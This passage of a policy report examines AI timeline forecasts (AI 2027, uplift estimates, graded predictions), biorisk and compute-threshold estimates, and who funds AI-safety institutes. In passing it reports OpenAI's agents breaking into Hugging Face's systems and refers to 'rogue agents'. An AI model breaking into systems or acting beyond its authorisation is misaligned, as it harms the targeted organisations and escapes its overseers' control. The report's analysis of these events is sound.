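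A bigger judgement is whether the doublings get faster. The authors gave this substantial weight, since an AI that can do month-long tasks may need few new skills to do year-long ones. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, a model would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year in 27 months, instead of 44 at a constant pace. It would reach tasks of a thousand working years 36 months from the start, and all further doublings would happen before month 40.

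In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique focused on this feature. With such a curve, the assumption of faster doublings leads to an early date almost regardless of the length of task that AI can do today. He argued that the authors had not justified the assumption well enough, and found that a curve they had shared publicly did not come from their model. The authors have since acknowledged the error in the graph.

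The project's contributors also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. Six months after publication, it quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work".

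The AI Futures Project had invited this kind of criticism by offering $100 for any error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. It released a rebuilt model on 31 December 2025, and a month later it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its dates had changed. By August 2026 its forecasters accepted much of the criticism of their old method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses", and that possibly no finite task length corresponds to an automated coder.

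They now preferred to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure, however. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may be biased towards their own product, reported an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers are unchanged, these starting points give very different dates.

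| Present uplift | Source | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |

After weighing all their methods, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the arrival of the automated coder, and Lifland gave January 2030. They differed much more on the date by which they were 90 percent confident it would arrive, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. A minister who asks for the AI Futures Project's forecast should therefore check which forecaster made it.

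### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* makes many claims that readers can check, which is unusual for policy advocacy or fiction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
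| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Personal-assistant agents | On sale, but not widely used | Broadly correct |

They then estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario, and arrived at an overall pace of about 65 percent. At that rate, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. They reached this figure by averaging the predictions within categories first. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They published both results but preferred the first method, though it was less flattering.

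The faulty graph made the forecast harder to grade. Task lengths had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's public graph. Most readers had seen only the graph.

Uplift was harder still to grade. The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers noticeably in early 2025. A METR experiment published that July found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the year. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, a member of the group said the category scored just 17 percent mainly because of this correction. The group now thinks uplift grew during 2025 from a lower starting point, and by late in the year had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning.

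Other people's forecasts for 2025 had some of the same faults. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, reviewed a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by December, but it reached only 81 percent. Their forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

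In 2026 AI progress began to catch up with the scenario. The group estimated overall progress at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace in July and 70 to 90 percent in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later.

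This was a serious miss for the group's current model, though it made the old scenario look more accurate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which forecast the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

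The revision also shows how quickly advice of this kind can go out of date. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he guessed there was an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that companies would automate AI research (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later he thought 2027 more likely than not. He had given the senators his honest view and was right to revise it in response to new evidence, but Congress usually takes more than six weeks to write a law.

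It isn't clear that his number mattered much at the hearing. The subcommittee met after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and its chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand the lead to China. A person could take either side on liability or on China whether the date is 2027 or 2035.

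### Six weeks, or two to three days

In July 2026 the group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommended a future rather than just describing one. It proposed slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. After the revision in November, the group's forecasters called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

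On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much smaller step, putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The next day the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the modelling slightly understated this effect.

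The gap between six weeks and three days arises because Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the training run can use whatever they find when it starts. On this view, the pace of research is the main limit on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, and postponing one run slows research only a little.

Lifland thought more of another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help develop the next one.

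| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the fastest phase of progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

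Nobody can check these figures, because we will never see what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time. They come from a group that had badly underestimated events in its modelling only weeks before. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, since it depends mainly on whether a measure slows research or only one training run. Delay is also only part of what Anthropic wanted. It said it needed the time for safety and security, and six weeks of work on preventing theft could be worthwhile even if the dangerous model arrives only three days late.

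### The same experts, month after month

A scenario reflects the judgement of a few people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, tried to capture a broader range of opinion with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It recruited about 340 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public for comparison. The surveys began in mid-2025, and the institute planned to run them monthly for three years.

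The same experts are surveyed each time so that a change in their answers shows that they have changed their minds. If each survey used different experts, the answers might differ because one sample was more optimistic.

In mid-2025 the institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The median expert placed AI at level 8. When the institute repeated the question nine months later, both groups had raised their expectations, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

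Officials can learn from this which way informed opinion is moving. But the institute will find the question hard to score, because no statistical office will report whether AI has reached level 9 in 2040. The panel has also answered questions whose outcomes are easier to measure. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. That forecast can be checked against survey data, but not for several years.

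The panel's composition matters because groups of forecasters have made errors of different sizes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result favours his position, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

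An official could correct for these tendencies, for instance by assuming the panel's dates are more likely to be too late than too early. But the experts may already be correcting for them. A panel that was too cautious in 2025 and has since been revising its forecasts towards faster progress may overshoot, and the official would then be correcting an error that no longer exists.

### A threshold that models had already crossed

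In a study of AI and biological risk published in July 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for conditional forecasts of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. GovAI researchers helped develop the study's methods.

| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
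| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. While the study was still under way, the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that an OpenAI model available in April 2025 had already done so. GovAI later described this as the study's main finding.

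The experts had given the 1.5 percent figure for a world in which the threshold was crossed in the 2030s, so it might not apply to the earlier result. Some might decide that the test was easier than they had thought and shows less about real laboratory work. Others might raise their estimate because governments had five fewer years to prepare. The institute would have to ask them again to find out.

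The table's last row may be the most useful to a government. The experts thought that two safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of added risk. A minister who doubts the numbers can still conclude that most specialists think the danger depends heavily on measures that governments and companies control. It is unclear whether any government has acted on the study, because the institute keeps most details of its advisory work confidential.

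### Counting the largest models

Epoch AI's main contribution to policy is its data on the computing power used to train important AI models. If that power keeps doubling about every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months. A legal threshold that covers only the largest model when the law passes would then cover the typical leading model less than two years later.

Several laws use training compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup>. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025, estimated how many models would exceed these thresholds by the end of 2028.

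| Threshold | Models caught |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 103 to 306 in total (90% interval) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 45 to 148 in total (90% interval) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year (median) |

If a review takes half a person-year, a regulator would need between 52 and 153 person-years to review all the models above the European threshold. A relative threshold would keep the workload near eight person-years annually. But it would release a model from supervision once rivals had trained something much bigger, even though the older model would be no safer than before.

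Companies now publish little about how they train their models, which makes this forecast hard to score, although in principle it is the easiest because it only requires a count. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, they guessed that nobody had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but they had "extremely wide uncertainty" about it. Epoch AI also has to estimate many of its figures. The European Commission may end up with the best count, because the AI Act requires developers to tell it when a model crosses the threshold.

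Policy changes can also make a forecast less useful. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in GovAI's study came from American export rules that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced their repeal in May, weeks after the study appeared. The estimate was still as accurate as before, and it became relevant again when California chose the same number. Technical change is a slower threat to this kind of forecast. GovAI has also examined how governance is affected as companies use more computing power to run models and less to train them. The forecast count could then be right even if the threshold no longer picks out the most capable systems.

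### What drives the estimate of 1.0 percent

Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone misuse biology, but the scores don't measure the risk of an attack. In a December 2025 GovAI report on AI and biological attacks by lone individuals, Luca Righetti built a simple model to estimate that risk from the scores, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

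Righetti's estimated rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year depends on both a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a dangerous virus and AI help with planning an attack. He values the 12,000 extra deaths expected each year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death.

The simplified calculation multiplies the number of people who want to cause such harm by the share who are able to, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. Doubling any one of these doubles the result. The table below assumes that the added risk is proportional to the added number of capable people.

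| Change to the assumptions | Added yearly risk | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 points | 12,000 |
| AI adds 5 points to the share of capable graduates, not 10 | 0.43 points | 6,000 |
| An epidemic kills a tenth as many people | 0.85 points | 1,200 |
| Safeguards prevent 80% of the added risk | 0.17 points | 2,400 |
| All of these together | 0.09 points | 120 |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they cut the answer by a factor of 100. Righetti also considered cases that would raise it, in which AI or other tools help discover new viruses and the damage is greater.

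It is also uncertain whether the conditions will hold. An official who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will should expect about 3,600 extra deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 estimated if the conditions hold. Righetti's 1.0 percent estimate depends on those conditions, so quoting it without them misrepresents it as an unconditional prediction.

The report's reviewers arrived at similar medians, but they may have started from Righetti's numbers, which makes their agreement weaker support. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had also found a roughly fivefold increase under its own condition, but GovAI contributed to both studies, which use different definitions.

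Even so, an estimate this rough can help with a decision. If Righetti's figure is right, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself by removing 1 percent of the added harm. If the true harm is ten times smaller, it has to remove 10 percent. An official who believes it would remove half can support it without settling whether the expected toll is 12,000 or 1,200. If the safeguard cost $50 billion a year, removing half the harm would just cover its cost at the higher toll but fall far short at the lower one.

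### Forecasting for a cause

The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI down, and it uses its forecasts to argue for this. Amodei, whose company would have to stop work, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Readers may reasonably wonder whether people with such firm views can estimate dates fairly.

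The group's forecast may have led it to advocate a pause, so the advocacy is not in itself a sign of bias. Someone who honestly concludes that dangerous AI is a year away has good reason to campaign against it. Kokotajlo was predicting rapid progress in 2021, long before *AI 2040*. The group's conduct also counts in its favour. It scored itself harshly in February 2026, published its members' disagreements, and moved its forecast dates later before moving them earlier again.

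Bias could still enter through choices that scoring the forecasts would not detect. The group decides which policies to model. It estimated Anthropic's delay at two to three days and had that figure ready within a day, when it would do most to make the company's step look small. It also rushed out the November revision because of the "urgency of the topic", while warning that the modelling might contain errors. A group that opposed a pause might have waited to check for them. Since the group came out in favour of 2040, all its published revisions have brought dates forward. These are a poor test of bias because outside evidence from METR justified the largest of them. A better test would be whether the group announces later dates as prominently if progress slows.

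One person's wishes have less influence on forecasts from expert panels and risk models, but someone still has to choose the questions and conditions. A table showing that AI raises the risk of an epidemic fivefold, and that safeguards remove nearly all of the increase, makes a strong case for safeguards even without an explicit recommendation. GovAI also advises companies and governments on such safeguards, so it would be awkward for GovAI to find that they have little effect.

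When a forecast comes from people campaigning for a policy, officials can guard against bias by getting a second forecast from people with no stake in it. *AI 2027* had a second forecast from the start, by FutureSearch, which estimated that superhuman coders would take three times as long to arrive as the campaigners expected. On the evidence available in November 2026, the campaigners' dates look closer to the truth.

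## 2023 to 2026: new donors, AI company money and the dispute over independence

FTX's collapse in November 2022 left Open Philanthropy as the only very large funder in AI policy. This created a risk that the same donor would pay for competing forecasts, which would make them weaker checks on each other. Several other very large funders have since joined it. Much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies, so critics ask whether institutes that depend on it can judge those companies fairly.

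### Who pays now

The table gives rough estimates from August 2026, based mostly on what the funders have published. The figures cover all work on AI safety, including technical research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
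| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |
| Coefficient's share | 74% | 56% |

The totals leave out two small funds with incomplete figures. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double what it appeared to move in the first half of the year, and the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from $130 million in announced grants. The table may also count some money twice, because Coefficient gives to other grantmakers and Dustin Moskovitz is helping to pay for Lightcone Commons.

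The $1 billion figure for Coefficient's AI giving looks too high. Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and about half of that will go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Spending the other half on AI would leave nothing for farm animals, pandemics or housing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also said in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Coefficient's share of the total falls to 43 percent if it gives $600 million to AI, and to 34 percent if it gives $400 million again.

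No funder publishes a total for policy institutes. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That leaves roughly $243 million of the estimated $400 million for everything else, including policy, training and career advice. Coefficient's known grants that year to IAPS, GovAI, Epoch AI and RAND total $21.1 million, or 5 percent of the $400 million. Coefficient also supports many smaller groups, so the figure for policy is between $21.1 million and $243 million.

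Coefficient's AI governance grants are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. The top of that range would pay for an institute of about ten people. IAPS's current grant averages nearly three times that amount per year.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it wanted to advise many donors, not just Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It turned its programmes into funds that other people can pay into, and invited anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on Coefficient to find and assess grants.

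Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of what Coefficient gave. But this has probably done little to diversify AI policy funding. Outside donors gave more than $300 million in the roughly two years before Coefficient changed its name, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of it went to global health.

If more donors join the AI fund, each will have less influence over an institute that receives money from it. Outsiders may also find it harder to tell whose money paid for a particular report.

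### From company shares to grants

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the company's pledge covers 5 percent of all its shares, it was worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

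In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give away. Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith that this could mean about $40 billion in giving a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His figure assumes that both companies go public and that the donors give away 10 percent of their assets each year. American private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5 percent a year, and donor-advised funds have no minimum.

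| Share prices | Assets | Giving at 10% a year | Giving at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ransohoff assumed | $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| A quarter lower | $278 billion | $27.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Half as high | $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |

AI policy institutes will get only a small part of the $37 billion, but they are small organisations. One percent would be $370 million, 31 times what GovAI spent in 2025.

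AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Anthropic still went public at a valuation 55 percent above the $965 billion Fortune (2026) reported in June, so the fall had not yet reduced the gifts expected from its founders. However, founders and employees usually cannot sell for several months after a flotation, and the price may be very different by then. An institute that hires in early 2027 because a donor has promised it shares takes much the same risk as FTX's grantees did.

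TNW argues that a crash would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the need for scrutiny grew. The budget cut is hard to dispute, but whether the need would grow depends on the cause of the crash. A company short of money may neglect safety, but if prices fell because AI was improving more slowly than investors had hoped, regulators would have more time.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that if a lot of money suddenly becomes available, donors will either push the few existing organisations beyond what they can handle, provoking a political backlash, or hold back altogether. He recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. GovAI nearly doubled its spending in 2025 and needed a much larger operations team, which suggests that building them could take some time.

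Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicts that the new donors will turn for advice to a few familiar organisations linked to effective altruism, such as Coefficient and Longview, which will then become very powerful. They could gain this power even if the number of donors grows from two to two thousand, because institutes would still have to satisfy the same few advisers.

### What Good Ventures' founders own

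Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it was a new company raising $124 million. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said that any large return would go to philanthropy and that they wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. The couple and their foundation own no shares in OpenAI.

The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) claims that the Anthropic shares are now worth more than $7.7 billion, make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, and compromise every organisation that Good Ventures supports. He mainly criticises METR, which he says is "on Anthropic's payroll".

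His valuation is plausible but probably a little high. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion by June 2026, almost 16 times as much. The same increase would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion, but the couple's stake would be worth less than that unless they bought more shares, because their fraction of the company would have shrunk each time Anthropic issued new ones. At November's valuation, a $7.7 billion stake would have grown to about $12 billion.

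The word "payroll" is wrong, because a grant from a shareholder's foundation is not a payment from Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot cancel it. But Bass has identified a real incentive that the transfer to a nonprofit did not remove. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but they have more to give away. If the stake is worth $12 billion, a 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce its value by $1.2 billion, roughly what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025.

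Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested early in Anthropic. He has said that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety. The largest published grants to IAPS, which refuses money from companies, therefore come from two sources with ties to Anthropic's shares.

These ties haven't stopped every grantee from taking positions unfavourable to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project has received money from Tallinn's fund, yet it called for an industry-wide pause, which would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals, and estimated that Anthropic's own delay would achieve very little. But this is one outspoken group, and there would be no public record if an institute softened a criticism to please a funder.

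Now that Anthropic is public, its shareholders will be able to sell their shares more easily. A foundation that replaced its Anthropic shares with a diversified portfolio would have little reason to care how the company performed. It would also miss further gains if the price kept rising, a large sacrifice for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible.

### When a company pays directly

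In August 2026, OpenAI awarded $1 million directly to 14 policy research projects on the economic and social effects of AI, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The recipients included the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, as well as groups in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026).

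The average grant is about $71,000 in cash, which would pay for a third of a person-year at GovAI's costs. An institute the size of the American Enterprise Institute can easily do without that. A small grant may still make staff hope for a larger one, and OpenAI gains by choosing which proposals go ahead. For example, Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute argued in The Atlantic in June, two months before OpenAI announced its grants, that the panic over data centres was overblown. OpenAI would presumably welcome this view, but it had no need to influence Mandel, who already held it.

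An earlier payment by OpenAI, to Epoch AI, caused more trouble. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it, and existing AI models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent. On the same day Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for their work.

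Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train models on them.

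Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 so that it could test models on questions whose answers OpenAI did not have. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more clearly from the start who was paying and who could see their work. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, lower than the score its client had reported. OpenAI may have scored higher because it used more computing power and a different set of problems.

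The harm was that readers, including forecasters who used the 25 percent score to judge how quickly AI was improving, did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen many of the answers. Had they known, they might well have believed the result anyway, but they would have had reason to wait for a second test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed a score.

Anthropic's Claude Corps programme will spend $150 million on placing 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, and at least 400 hosts will also receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Most hosts will probably have nothing to do with AI policy, but if a think tank that advises on AI regulation took a fellow, it would have someone on Anthropic's payroll working there. Bass wrongly claims that METR has this arrangement.

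### The charges since 2025

The Trump administration's criticism went further than Politico's 2023 reporting, which had concentrated on fellows in Congress. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California's laws to regulate the whole country (Fortune, 2025).

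In November Sacks extended the charge to donors and think tanks, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks argued that this money had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

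The sum is believable, since funders gave about half as much in 2025 alone. But much of the money pays for technical research, which is unlikely to frighten the public. As evidence of the effect on opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same poll found similar shares to the American one in Canada (40 percent) and the Netherlands (36 percent), where these donors have presumably spent far less. General differences between countries seem to explain the gap better than a campaign aimed at Americans.

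An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. Adelstein's argument was good in 2025 but is weaker now. In a Politico poll reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

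The dispute grew much more intense in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly about AI's dangers and President Trump rejected an international slowdown. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by the president's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, had described organisations that warn about AI as backed by Anthropic's allies. The administration also had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had sued it after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

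Some of the ties that critics describe are well documented. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years and now leads the Secure AI Project, which promotes state AI safety laws and does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The project responded to the charge of partisanship by saying that it supports both Republican and Democratic legislators, but its response did not address who funds it.

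The claims about scale are less reliable. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a single political network of donors and people behind Anthropic. About $37.8 billion of its total, or 86 percent, is money that donors have pledged but not yet given. The total also includes Coefficient's past grants, many of which paid for malaria treatment or campaigns for better conditions on farms. The report is more reliable on Moskovitz's politics. It counts $135 million in political donations from him, all to Democrats, which helps explain why Republicans distrust institutes that his foundation supports.

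RAND's critics in 2023 objected to its private money. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that more than half of RAND's funding comes from the federal government. An institute that tried to satisfy both groups would have to refuse large donors and government contracts, and few could survive on their remaining income.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies than others do. That may be true of his staff, but it is harder to accept about the donors unless they have sold their shares.

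The critics have shown who funds many of these organisations and who knows whom, but not that anyone began to warn about AI in order to enrich Anthropic. The dates make this unlikely, since the Future of Humanity Institute was studying the risks of AI years before Anthropic existed and Open Philanthropy began funding such work in 2015. People who worried about AI before they invested in it could still be slow to notice when their investments affect their judgement.

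### Who backs the critics

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm whose technology investments could lose value under strict rules. The conservative billionaire Philip Anschutz owns the Washington Examiner. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has long worked for Founders Fund, another venture capital firm. Like other American nonprofits, the Bull Moose Project and Foundation for Freedom Online don't have to name their donors publicly, whereas Coefficient publishes most of its grants. None of this makes the critics wrong, but if a donor's shares are grounds for suspicion, that applies to both sides.

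The campaign groups on both sides also receive industry money. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules, has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *The Influence Machine*. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, had raised $80 million by June 2026, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

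Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy, can keep its donors secret under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. So can Public First Action, which had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to political committees when Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Bass accuses Transformer's publisher, a journalism nonprofit called the Tarbell Center, of spreading AI doom with money from the same donors. But Transformer criticised Public First Action even though the two are supposedly on the same side, which is evidence against the idea that these donors control what their grantees publish.

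These groups are not think tanks and have far fewer limits on political spending. But if IAPS and Public First Action support the same rule, officials may not distinguish between a study by one and an advertisement by the other. A campaign that angers members of Congress can therefore hurt research institutes that had no part in it.

### Do long-term risks crowd out present harms?

Critics on the left have also feared since before 2023 that rich donors' interest in distant catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, for instance through biased decisions or surveillance at work. The AI Now Institute says the public should not accept the future that large technology companies present as inevitable. It argues that this future would take power from ordinary people whether or not the technology works well. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 can add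 to the impression that this future is inevitable, even if the forecasters want to prevent it.

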